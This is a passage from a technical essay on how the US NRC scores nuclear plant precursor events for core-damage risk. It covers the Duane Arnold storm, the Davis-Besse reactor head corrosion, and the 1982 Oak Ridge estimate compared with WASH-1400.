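| Generator with the bypassed strainer twice as likely to stop running | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

Six of the nine alternatives put the event's core-damage probability above 10⁻³, which would have made it a significant precursor. Only two lowered the estimate, neither by more than 27 percent. These results partly reflect which assumptions the analyst chose to test, but several choices in the published analysis also tended to lower the estimate. He acknowledged that one of them, using the portable equipment with the larger steam-driven pump, might be too optimistic because nobody had analyzed that combination.

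The analysis also gave a range for the CCDP, from 1 × 10⁻⁴ at the 5th percentile to 2 × 10⁻³ at the 95th. This range reflects uncertainty in the model's inputs but not in its structure. The result without portable equipment is almost four times the upper end of the range, but ignoring that equipment would be too pessimistic. The other alternatives all give values between 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.9 × 10⁻³. The calculation therefore gives the order of magnitude with some confidence but is not precise enough to show whether the CCDP was just above or just below the 10⁻³ threshold.

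### Repair of broken equipment

Repair means fixing the failed part, which usually takes longer than finding another way to do its job. Duane Arnold's SPAR model included a chance that the crew would repair a broken diesel generator during a blackout. Hunter removed this chance starting about an hour into a blackout, when operators would probably have declared that it would be a long one. By then the staff would be busy connecting the portable equipment. They would also be disconnecting equipment to save the batteries, which could make it impossible to restart a diesel generator.

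His reasoning shows why an analyst cannot simply assume that the crew has a separate chance to repair each thing that breaks. The same few people would have to do all the work, and one remedy can interfere with another. For two pairs of tasks, such as connecting the fire pump and connecting the portable pump, he assumed that a crew that failed at one would also fail at the other.

### Failures that share a cause

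The CCDP of 10⁻² for the imaginary plant assumed that the two trains fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of train failures come from a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or the same faulty repair. When one train fails and the analyst cannot tell why, the chance that the other will also fail is about 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.06. The CCDP rises from 10⁻² to 6 × 10⁻², and the ΔCDP for 30 days also rises about sixfold, to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

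An analyst who can show that the cause was confined to one train, for example because a crew had taken it out for planned maintenance, can use the lower figure. The score of a failed generator may therefore depend on an engineering judgment about why it failed. The same loss of power with the same failed train scores 2 × 10⁻³ if the analyst assumes crew recovery and no shared cause, and 6 × 10⁻², or 30 times as much, if the analyst assumes a possible shared cause and no recovery.

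At Duane Arnold, storm debris was an obvious shared cause. It clogged one strainer, and the pressure drop across the other reached 11 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 15. The SPAR model's ordinary figures for both strainers clogging together came from failures of every kind, so Hunter replaced them with figures for environmental failures, in which about one case in eight affected both strainers. The second strainer never reached its limit, but the model still included a chance of it clogging because of the rule about observed successes.

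### How long the fault lasted

For a degraded condition, the ΔCDP is proportional to the exposure time, so any percentage error in the time produces the same percentage error in the ΔCDP. The NRC counts all the time the equipment could not have done its job. This is often much longer than the outage that a plant records under its license, which typically starts when someone discovers the fault. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists exposure times of 274 days for a failed ventilation control for a diesel generator at Catawba 2 in South Carolina and 195 days for an oil leak on a generator at FitzPatrick in New York.

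At the imaginary plant, 274 days without one train would give a ΔCDP of about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The Catawba fault was graded White, which means less than 10⁻⁵. Real plants rely on steam-driven pumps, portable equipment and the chance of restoring grid power, all of which the imaginary plant lacks.

Analysts often have to infer when a fault began. If a generator fails a monthly test because a mechanic left a part loose after the previous test, the exposure time is the full 30 days. If the part was equally likely to break on any day, the average exposure is 15 days and the score is half as large.

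Some faults disable equipment only after it has run for a while. Hunter (2025), in *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator ‘1B’ During Testing*, describes the Sequoyah failure of September 2023, in which alarms sounded about four and a half hours into a 24-hour test. SPAR models generally require a generator to run for 24 hours, so they count one that stops after five as failed. In a real emergency, those hours would still have helped, because the grid might have come back and decay heat would have fallen. An analyst who models such a generator as one that never starts will therefore overstate the risk, but counting the early hours means deciding how long every earlier run would have lasted.

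## How the damaged reactor head at Davis-Besse was scored

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. SPAR models have no failure probability for a slowly corroding reactor vessel, so the NRC's analysts had to rely on burst tests and simulations from outside the ordinary method. They took almost three years to give the event a final score.

### What workers found in 2002

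The lid, or head, of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel was a steel cap 18 feet across and about 6 inches thick that weighed 80 tons. Vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the drives for the control rods. The water underneath contained dissolved boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. A stainless steel lining about a quarter of an inch thick protected the inside of the head. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure by itself.

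The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and inspect the nozzles. Its owner, FirstEnergy, found lengthwise cracks in three nozzles that had let water leak out, and told the NRC on 27 February, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. One of the three had also begun to crack around its circumference. While workers were repairing nozzle 3, it came loose and moved toward its neighbor. On 7 March they found that it had moved because acid from the leak had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity beside it, through the full thickness of the steel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only the lining had held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The lining had bulged slightly and cracked but had not burst.

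FirstEnergy found two more faults while the reactor was shut down. In September it concluded that loose paint and other debris in the containment building could clog the emergency sump, a pit that collects spilled water so pumps can reuse it. In October it found that the same debris could wreck the high-pressure emergency cooling pumps.

### An accident that had not started

The lining held, so the plant had no loss-of-coolant accident or other initiating event. The NRC therefore treated the three faults as a degraded condition and calculated a ΔCDP. Unlike a broken generator, the damaged head made an initiating event more likely, because a burst lining would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covered the year from February 2001 to February 2002, when all three faults were present. The analysts had to estimate the chance that the head would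 fail during that year, the size of the resulting hole, and the chance that emergency cooling would then fail too.

### How likely the lining was to burst

Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplied most of the rupture probabilities. They first tested how a thin lining fails (Thadani, 2004, *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*). They cut 11 disks from the vessel of a canceled plant, machined a 6-inch round cavity through the thick steel of each, and put the exposed lining under pressure. They had cut a 2-inch crack into eight of the linings, between 10 and 85 percent of the way through. The tests showed that a cracked lining fails by tearing, so the engineers switched from a calculation that considered only the metal's strength to a model that included the size of the cracks and the toughness of the steel.

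The cracks in the real lining formed a network about 2 inches long and at most 0.1 inch deep. The engineers built a computer model of the cavity that represented this network in two ways. If the network behaved as a single crack of that length and maximum depth, the lining would have burst at 2,700 to 3,300 psi, with a median of 3,000. If only the longest continuous crack mattered, the median would have been 5,250 psi. Thadani preferred the lower estimate, which follows the engineering code's convention for clusters of cracks. That estimate was still well above the operating pressure of 2,165 psi and the 2,500 psi at which the relief valves open.

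These figures describe the lining on the day the plant shut down. The precursor analysts wanted to estimate the chance that it would have failed during the preceding year, which depended on how fast the cavity and the cracks were growing. Nobody had measured either rate, so the Oak Ridge team asked experts for plausible ranges for the size of the cavity in February 2001 and the age of the original flaw, and combined them with ranges for the growth rates. The team then simulated many versions of the year and checked in each one whether the lining would have failed and how large the hole would have been.

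The lining held in about 80 percent of the simulated years. Its failure caused a small break in 17 percent, a medium break in 0.5 percent and a large break in 2.6 percent. NRC analysts added a 1 percent chance of a medium break to account for the possibility that a cracked nozzle would snap and shoot out of the head.

| Size of break | Ordinary chance per year | Estimated chance in the year to February 2002 |
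|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 |
| Medium | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.026 |

The plant therefore had about a one in five chance of a loss-of-coolant accident that year, which seems high for a lining that could probably have held 3,000 psi when workers found it. The estimate was this high because the simulations treated the final size of the cavity as uncertain, even though engineers had measured it. The analysts also used the plant's record of pressure surges to estimate the risk from the lining exactly as found. That chance of a break over a year was about 2 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times lower.

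The higher figure follows the same rule that analysts apply to a diesel generator that happens to work during a blackout. Nobody had been controlling the cavity, so it could have grown faster than it did, and an analyst who used only its actual size would be counting good luck as safety. I find no flaw in that reasoning, but it makes the score depend heavily on growth rates that came from expert opinion.

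 Thadani was unsure even whether the cavity was still growing when the plant shut down.

### The sump and the pumps

A break in the head would not by itself have damaged the core. Emergency pumps would first have injected water from a large outdoor tank. Before the tank ran dry, the crew would have had to switch to recirculation, in which the pumps draw spilled water from the sump and return it to the reactor. Every emergency cooling train draws from the same sump through the same screen, so enough debris on the screen can make them all fail at once.

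The SPAR model gave the sump a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a figure from a 1989 study. WASH-1400 had used one in a million, with little explanation. By 2002 an NRC research program on clogged sumps had estimated much higher probabilities, mostly between 0.4 and 0.9 for a large pipe break at an American pressurized water reactor. For a large pipe break at Davis-Besse, the analysts used 0.6, which is 12,000 times the SPAR value, even without the extra debris.

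A break in the head was less likely to clog the sump than a broken pipe, because there was almost no fibrous insulation near the head to tear loose. Fibers trap paint chips on the screen and form a mat like concrete. Allowing for the debris, the analysts chose a range of clogging probabilities for each size of break and took the geometric mean, the square root of the lowest value times the highest. The results were 0.2 for a large break, 0.03 for a medium one and 0.003 for a small one. Pumps can sometimes keep running behind a partly blocked screen, so the analysts multiplied these figures by the chance that the pumps would stop, which was 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. They gave the crew no credit for other remedies, because Davis-Besse had no procedure for a clogged sump and no piping for flushing the screen backward.

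The high-pressure pumps each had a bearing lubricated by the pumped water, and tests showed that even a little fiber in the water would soon destroy the pump. The analysts therefore assumed that these pumps would always fail during recirculation after a small or medium break. The crew could still have saved the core by cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure until the low-pressure pumps could take over. The model put the chance of the crew failing to do this in time at 0.06 after a medium break and 0.001 after a small one.

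### How the faults combined

Most of the score came from a large break followed by a clogged sump:

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³

A 0.01 chance that the crew would fail to switch to recirculation at all brought the probability of this sequence to 4.4 × 10⁻³. The other main sequences were less likely.

| Break | What fails next | Core damage probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Recirculation, mostly because the sump clogs | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
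| Medium | High-pressure pumps, then the crew's rapid cooldown | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | Low-pressure recirculation, mostly because the sump clogs | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Small | High-pressure pumps, then the crew's cooldown | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Small | Decay heat removal and low-pressure recirculation | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All sequences | | 6.2 × 10⁻³ |

Subtracting the plant's ordinary annual risk of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ leaves a ΔCDP of about 6 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 170. Large breaks accounted for about an eighth of the chance of a break but about 70 percent of the score.

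The NRC's analysts also ran the model with some of the faults removed:

| Faults included | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| Pumps only | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sump debris only | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Damaged head only | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Damaged head and pumps | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Damaged head and sump | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| All three | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The separate scores add up to about a tenth of the combined score, because a clogged sump matters only after a break and the damaged head made a break hundreds or thousands of times more likely. Some of the sump's effect came from the new research rather than the debris. With the updated figures for a clean sump, the head and the pumps would have scored between 2 × 10⁻³ and 4 × 10⁻³.

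NRC inspectors had already graded each fault separately, rating the head Red, the sump Yellow and the pumps White. Baranowsky (2004), in *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review*, confirmed that the precursor program's scores for the individual faults were similar to these grades. Readers could not have learned from the colors that the three faults together were ten times worse than the worst one alone.

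### The range around the score

The NRC published no probability distribution for the score, because neither the rupture model nor the sump estimates came with distributions the analysts could use. Instead, they changed one group of assumptions at a time. The score ranged from 3 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻² with different assumptions about the cavity, from 2 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻² with different assumptions about the sump's reliability, and from 5 × 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³ with different assumptions about the pumps' reliability.

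Much of this spread came from uncertainty about the size of the break. In simulations using nine sets of assumptions about the cavity, the chance that the lining would break at all ranged only from 14 to 25 percent, but the chance of a large break ranged from 0.003 to 8.6 percent.

All of these cases were above 10⁻³, so the Davis-Besse event's status as a significant precursor was more secure than the Duane Arnold storm's place just below that threshold. In 2004 the NRC ranked Davis-Besse behind only four other events since 1979. The analysts listed some doubts they had not tested, including that other experts or other questions might have produced different growth rates.

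### The estimate from 2001

NRC staff had estimated the risk at Davis-Besse once before, while the cavity was still hidden. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found nozzles with cracks around their circumference that could have made a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The staff drafted an order, *Order Modifying License* (2001), to take effect on 31 December, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

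The staff explained its reasons in the NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's Bulletin 2001-01*, written at the end of November. FirstEnergy's risk figures ranged from acceptable to a level the agency would not normally permit. The staff believed the true value was in between, and judged that the plant could run for the remaining 75 days or so without undue risk to the public.

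*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* is a 2002 critique by two advocacy groups, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service and the Union of Concerned Scientists. It reproduces the range the staff showed the commissioners' assistants for the increase in core damage frequency, which was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The final precursor score, 6 × 10⁻³ for one year, is about 46 times the top of that range and more than 5,000 times the bottom.

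Most of this gap came from faults that the staff did not know about. The 2001 figures covered only the danger that a cracked nozzle would break off. When the precursor analysts later scored that danger alone, assuming an ordinary sump and working pumps, they got 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a year, which is inside the staff's range. For the six weeks that the plant ran past the proposed deadline, they got 6 × 10⁻⁶. The staff's estimate was reasonable for the hazard they had modeled, but that hazard was less than a hundredth of the total risk.

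Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), was harsher. Its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the estimate flawed and too low, and noted that even this estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepts. The NRC staff had also not analyzed the uncertainty. GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown a range so wide that the estimate had little value for the decision.

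There were also signs of a problem that the model did not cover. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about boric acid deposits on the head and air monitors clogged with boric acid, but did not understand what they meant. According to the advocacy groups, deposits had kept FirstEnergy from examining about a third of the nozzles in 2000, and the company had not seen the four nozzles at the top of the head in any of its last three inspections. Nozzle 3 was near the center of the head. A risk calculation could not use this evidence, because nobody had included corrosion of the head as a possible cause of an accident.

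### How fast the cavity grew

FirstEnergy's investigation in 2002 concluded that the corrosion began as early as 1996 and continued for about five years. In 2006 Exponent, an engineering consultancy that FirstEnergy had hired, argued that most of the cavity had formed in four or five months, between October or November 2001 and the shutdown in February 2002. Powers (2007) sent the report's main chapters to the NRC on FirstEnergy's behalf as *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10*.

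Exponent relied on new tests at Argonne National Laboratory, in which cracks in metal from nozzle 3 grew three to four times as fast as the 2002 investigation had assumed. Working back from the crack's final length, Exponent concluded that the nozzle had barely begun to leak in the spring of 2000. As the crack lengthened, the leak kept more of the steel wet and the cavity deepened faster. In late 2001 the cavity reached a second crack, in the weld around the nozzle, and the leak rate jumped from about 0.02 to 0.16 gallons per minute. Exponent argued that the combined jet of water and acid then removed most of the steel.

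The faster crack growth is the best-supported part of this account, since it came from tests for the NRC on the actual metal. The speed of the corrosion is less certain. The highest rate Exponent cited from experiments was about 11 inches a year, which would remove 4 or 5 inches of steel in five months. The cavity reached about 8 inches from the nozzle, so the account works only if a cavity already existed in October, the jet cut away extra steel, or both, and Exponent assumed both.

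FirstEnergy also had a financial interest in the fast timeline. It had commissioned the report for an arbitration with the nuclear industry's insurer, and the timeline implied that no inspection in 2000 could have found the cavity. NRC staff did not settle how fast the cavity had grown. Their *Assessment of Exponent Report Project Number BN63097.001* (Cullen and Collins, 2007) checked only whether the inspection rules introduced after 2002 would catch such a fast-growing cavity in time, and concluded that they would.

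How quickly the cavity formed affects the exposure time. If it formed in four or five months, bare lining held the pressure for less than half of the year that the NRC scored. An analyst who scaled the score by time, as for a broken generator, would reduce it to between 2 × 10⁻³ and 2.5 × 10⁻³, and the event would still be a significant precursor.

That shortcut does not work well here because a growing cavity becomes more dangerous each day, unlike a generator that stays broken. A cavity that grew this fast would have been much closer to bursting the lining by February 2002 than one that had been growing for five years. The shorter exposure would carry a higher risk per day, so the total could be lower or higher than the NRC's figure.

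The fast timeline would also make the 2001 decision look worse. About a third of the cavity's rapid growth would have happened between 31 December and 16 February, when the plant was running only because the NRC had dropped its order. On the slow timeline, the danger had been building for years, and those weeks added relatively little to it.

Estimates of how much longer the lining would have lasted varied widely, reflecting how little was known about the growth of the damage. In April 2004, Thadani reported 2 to 13 months, with a median of 5. Five months later, *Reports Detailing Structural Analysis of Corrosion Wastage at Davis Besse* (Kirk, 2004) gave 2 to 22 months.

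### Scoring damage that nobody has found

A fault can be scored as a precursor only after someone finds it. Davis-Besse's damaged head added nothing to the NRC's count of precursors during 2001, although the plant's condition that year later received one of the highest scores in the program's history. FirstEnergy planned to repair the nozzles without knowing about the cavity, and discovered it only because nozzle 3 moved. The plant then stayed shut for two years, during which engineers found the faults in the sump and the pumps.

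Both of those faults dated from the plant's construction in the 1970s, but the analysis counted them for only one year. On their own, they added about 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the core-damage probability, so the uncounted years add up to roughly 10⁻⁴. That is small compared with the risk from the damaged head, but it would have been an important precursor if anyone had scored it as a single event.

Analysts could not have learned where to look from the standard model. In the Davis-Besse SPAR model, the sump ranked 70th among components by how much its failure would raise the plant's risk. Large breaks were so rare in the model that the sump's reliability hardly mattered, and the ranking changed only once the head was known to be corroding. The model did not include the corrosion, so analysts had to estimate its probability from tests on 11 steel disks, a computer model of one cavity and expert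 opinion. To score another kind of hidden damage, such as a cracked pipe support or a decaying cable, they would first need to model the physics of that damage.

Inspections can at least show how common a known kind of damage is. By 2007 the owners of 19 of the 23 plants at lowest risk of nozzle cracking had examined all their nozzles, about 1,400 in total, and found possible cracks in one nozzle.

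## The 1982 Oak Ridge estimate and its clash with WASH-1400

The Davis-Besse score described one plant over one year. Two decades earlier, Minarick and Kukielka had added up the scores of the most serious events since 1969 to estimate how often American reactors suffered severe core damage. Their estimate was far higher than the WASH-1400 figure. Over the next year, the NRC, the nuclear industry and Minarick and Kukielka's employer tried to interpret it.

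### From 19,400 reports to 52 events

Minarick and Kukielka worked for Science Applications, a consulting firm under contract to Oak Ridge. They began with abstracts of about 19,400 event reports, which covered 432 reactor-years of operation between 1969 and 1979. They kept an event for further review if a safety system had failed outright, if two or more things had failed at once, or if the plant had lost offsite power or suffered a rarer upset. They also kept unplanned starts of safety equipment, events that the plant's designers had not foreseen, and any event that an experienced reader thought could have led to core damage.

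The analysts kept 169 of the remaining 529 reports as precursors, because the event had disabled a whole safety function, weakened at least two, or begun with an unusual upset. They drew event trees for each precursor and calculated the probability that it would have led to severe core damage. They called 52 of the events significant because this probability was about 1 in 1,000 or more.

On 21 July 1982 Minarick explained the work to the five commissioners who head the NRC, in a meeting transcribed as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982). He guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the 529 reports had been selected under the final, subjective criterion. To check the screening, his team had reread a random tenth of the abstracts and concluded that it had found about 83 percent of the precursors in the file.

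Missed precursors lower the estimate, and so do event reports that omit important details. In February 1983 a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outside experts who advise the NRC, discussed the study. According to the minutes (ACRS 1983), an analyst from the NRC's licensing staff complained that the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident, had received a low score. Minarick replied that the plant's report had included too little about the cut in flow from the high-pressure pumps. The Davis-Besse event therefore added very little to the estimate, although it was the best warning in the file.

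### How an event got its score

The analysts took most of their failure probabilities from the precursors themselves. Auxiliary feedwater, for example, had failed eight times in the eleven years. They weighted each failure by how hard it would have been to fix within 20 to 30 minutes: 0.1 if an operator could easily have fixed it from the control room, 0.5 if someone had to go to the broken equipment, and 1 if nobody could have fixed it in time. The weights for the eight failures added up to 6.1. Plants did not report successful starts, so the analysts estimated from test schedules and shutdowns that the pumps had been called on about 5,600 times. Dividing 6.1 by 5,600 gave a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³.

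Minarick took the commissioners through one precursor, at Calvert Cliffs, where the emergency diesel generators had been out of service for 7.5 hours. He multiplied the chance of losing the grid during those hours by the chances that the plant's own turbine would fail to keep the plant supplied, that the crew would fail to get the diesels going, and that they would also fail to start the one steam-driven feedwater pump:

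0.041 × (7.5/8,760) × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶

The frequency of 0.041 per year for losing offsite power came from the event reports, but the last three factors were engineering judgment. Relying on judgment mattered little for a score so far below the cutoff, but a great deal for the events at the top of the list.

### From scores to a frequency

The 52 scores appear in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), written by six other employees of Science Applications.

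| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2, loss of feedwater and stuck-open relief valve, March 1979 | 1.0 |
| Browns Ferry 1, cable fire, March 1975 | 0.39 |
| Rancho Seco, loss of instruments, March 1978 | 0.25 |
| Four failures of auxiliary feedwater, 1974–1977 | 0.025 each |
| The other 45 events | About 0.2 together |
| All 52 | About 1.94 |

Three Mile Island scored 1 because the accident happened. Dividing 1.94 by 432 reactor-years gives 4.5 × 10⁻³, the top of the published range.

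Accounts of what went into the sum differ slightly. The ACRS minutes describe it as the total for all 52 significant events, which matches the arithmetic. Minarick told the commissioners that he had used only events in which an upset occurred, leaving out faults that plants found by testing, and had then added an allowance for losses of main feedwater, which plants did not generally have to report. The choice hardly affects the result, because the sum would still exceed 4 × 10⁻³ without the four feedwater failures, none of which coincided with an upset.

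The commissioners had trouble with a total above 1, and the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, said he did not understand a probability greater than 1.0. The 1.94 is better read as the number of core-damage accidents the analysts would have expected from these events, and one actually occurred. Minarick thought the method overcounted because it gave no credit for equipment that had worked. He estimated the excess at about a factor of 3 and divided by it to get the lower end of the range, 1.7 × 10⁻³. In the ACRS minutes he gives a different reason, that the original sum had treated failures within an event as independent when some were linked.

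The reduction seems too large. A frequency of 1.7 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year over 432 reactor-years implies 0.73 accidents, so the correction must have reduced Three Mile Island's score as well as those of the near misses. If Three Mile Island keeps its full weight and only the other 51 scores are divided by 3, the frequency is about 3 × 10⁻³.

Robert Bernero, who ran the NRC's risk analysis division, wrote in the report's foreword that the full meaning and limitations of the calculations were "not clear". He expected that some of the scores were too high and that the screening had missed some events. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center in charge of the work, noted in the preface that Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. He asked whether anyone could have said in early 1979 that such an accident would happen once in 4 years or once in 100. His rough guess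 was that the estimate could be 2 to 3 times too low or 10 to 100 times too high.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

At about 12:20 on 22 March 1975, while the Browns Ferry 1 reactor in Alabama was at full power, a fire started in the room where the plant's electrical cables spread out to their equipment. Twenty minutes later, instruments and controls for the emergency cooling systems began to behave strangely. The operators shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later they lost electrical boards that supplied the cooling equipment. Around 1 p.m. the valves on the main steam lines closed, which stopped the steam-driven feedwater pumps and cut the reactor off from its condenser. The fire had also disabled the two emergency systems that could pump water in at high pressure.

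The crew opened relief valves by remote control at 1:20 to lower the pressure until ordinary low-pressure pumps could feed the reactor. The water level fell to about four feet above the fuel, compared with a normal level of nearly 17 feet, but did not drop further. At 6 p.m. the relief valves lost their air supply and closed, and only the small pumps that supply the control rod drives could still push water in. The crew did not get the relief valves working again until 9:50, or establish normal shutdown cooling until the next morning.

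Minarick and Kukielka scored the fire at 0.39. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, reviewed the study in September 1982 and put the figure below 3.6 × 10⁻³, about a hundred times lower. Both groups used essentially the same event tree but disagreed about the numbers in it.

| Failure | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| No water at high pressure | 1.0 | 0.05 |
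| No way to lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| No water at low pressure | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The core survives if the plant can inject water at high pressure, or if the crew can lower the pressure and then inject it. Oak Ridge's figures give 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33. Other branches of the tree, such as long-term cooling, account for the rest of the 0.39. INPO's figures give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 3.5 × 10⁻³. The first row alone accounts for a factor of 20 in the gap.

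Basin and colleagues reviewed the options for supplying high-pressure water and concluded that Oak Ridge's value of 1.0 was too pessimistic. One control-rod-drive pump ran throughout the fire and delivered about 100 gallons per minute. By one calculation, 218 gallons per minute would have kept the core covered from 40 minutes after shutdown, and the crew could have supplied about 225 by opening a single valve on a test line. They could also have connected the neighboring reactor's pumps.

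The crew did none of this. INPO's failure probability of 0.05 implies that operators dealing with a fire and unreliable instruments would have found such a route 19 times out of 20 if they had needed one. That seems too generous, though they had less reason to look while other pumps were working. If they had an even chance of finding one, and Oak Ridge's other figures are right, the fire scores about 0.2, which would still make it one of the three worst events on the list.

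### The light bulb at Rancho Seco

Rancho Seco was a pressurized water reactor in California of the same make as Three Mile Island. On 20 March 1978, an operator changing a light bulb in the control room dropped it into the panel and caused a short circuit. The plant lost much of its non-nuclear instrumentation, which measures temperatures, pressures and water levels. As a result, auxiliary feedwater did not reach the steam generators, which normally carry away the reactor's heat, and they boiled dry. The crew recovered the plant. A year later, the accident at Three Mile Island also began with a loss of feedwater.

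Oak Ridge gave the event a score of 0.25. INPO put it below 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 700 times lower, which was an even wider gap than for Browns Ferry. Cottrell told the advisory committee that the two groups differed mainly in how much credit they gave operators for fixing failures. Where Oak Ridge entered a 1, meaning no chance of a fix, INPO entered 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01.

Neither the instruments at Rancho Seco nor the relief valve at Three Mile Island counted as safety equipment under the NRC's rules. Bernero thought a basic lesson of the list was that analysts had to look at the whole plant.

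### What the reviewers accepted

INPO's scores were lower than Oak Ridge's for every event but one. It judged 14 of the 52 events not significant by its own criteria and objected that Oak Ridge had counted some partial failures as complete. At Davis-Besse in December 1977, for example, the auxiliary feedwater pumps had started but lost their speed control. INPO put the failure probability of auxiliary feedwater at 2.15 × 10⁻⁴, a fifth of Oak Ridge's figure. It also questioned adding real failures to the probabilities of failures that had not happened.

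Basin and colleagues wrote their review because outside criticism had worried the company's management. They were judging colleagues' work, so they had reasons both to defend it and to distance the firm from it. They endorsed the screening and the ranking. They thought other analysts might order the events differently, but they considered a method that put Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco at the top sensible. They attributed the differences between Oak Ridge's and INPO's scores largely to a systematic difference in judgment between the two groups of experts.

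They would not accept the frequency as an absolute estimate because Oak Ridge had applied average failure rates to plants that differed greatly and had given no uncertainty ranges. The NRC's own work had shown that the reliability of auxiliary feedwater varied by as much as a factor of 100 between plants. They called the result a "semi-quantitative indicator" of past performance, useful for comparison with the same indicator for later years.

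Minarick and Kukielka also did not think their estimate could predict anything, because plants change after they have failures. Point Beach and Kewaunee, for example, had removed the fine strainers that clogged their auxiliary feedwater pumps. This is a strong objection to using the estimate as a forecast, but not to using it as a description of 1969 to 1979, which is all they claimed for it.

Some NRC staff were also wary. Bob Dennig, a reliability specialist in the office that analyzed operating data, told the commissioners that he valued the ranking but would not focus on the core-damage frequency. At the advisory committee, the analyst from the licensing staff objected to giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1. He wanted to score it like any other precursor, by taking the early failures as given and calculating the chance of the rest. According to the committee's minutes, the research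 office, which had paid for the study, had not yet formed an opinion on the method.

Bernero was more willing to use the figure. He advised reading it only to the nearest power of ten, as about 10⁻³, and said this was roughly ten times the level the NRC was then considering as a design goal.

### How wrong WASH-1400 was

Oak Ridge's range is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 to 15 times its upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Cottrell nevertheless thought the difference was quite likely not statistically significant. The simplest test is to ignore the near misses and count accidents. If the WASH-1400 estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of at least one core melt in 432 reactor-years would have been about 2 percent. At the upper bound it would have been about 12 percent. The Three Mile Island accident alone is therefore good evidence that 5 × 10⁻⁵ was too low for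 the industry as a whole, but it does not show by how much.

Whether the near misses strengthen that evidence depends on whose scores one uses.

| Scores included in the sum | Result per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| All 52, as Oak Ridge scored them | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Oak Ridge's, without Three Mile Island | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Oak Ridge's, without Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
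| INPO's upper limits, without Three Mile Island | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Excluding Three Mile Island, INPO's scores bring the total almost down to the WASH-1400 figure. INPO did not score four minor events. The two estimates are not fully independent, because INPO took some of its modeling from WASH-1400, including the fault tree for high-pressure water at Browns Ferry. If WASH-1400 underestimated how often backup systems fail, INPO's scores would tend to share the error. Most of Oak Ridge's excess over WASH-1400 comes from a few judgments about whether operators could have prevented core damage. Depending on those judgments, the frequency estimated from the near misses can be close to WASH-1400's or forty times higher.

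The comparison of individual failure rates is more informative, because it relies less on what operators might have done.

| Quantity | Oak Ridge | WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power, per year | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| Small loss-of-coolant accident in a pressurized water reactor, per year | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Failure of auxiliary feedwater, per demand | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure of high-pressure injection in a pressurized water reactor, per demand | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.6 × 10⁻³ |

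Most of the figures in the two studies were within a factor of ten of each other, and WASH-1400's were sometimes more pessimistic. But WASH-1400 had badly underestimated both small leaks and auxiliary feedwater failures, the two faults that combined at Three Mile Island. Even INPO's figure for auxiliary feedwater failure was six times WASH-1400's.

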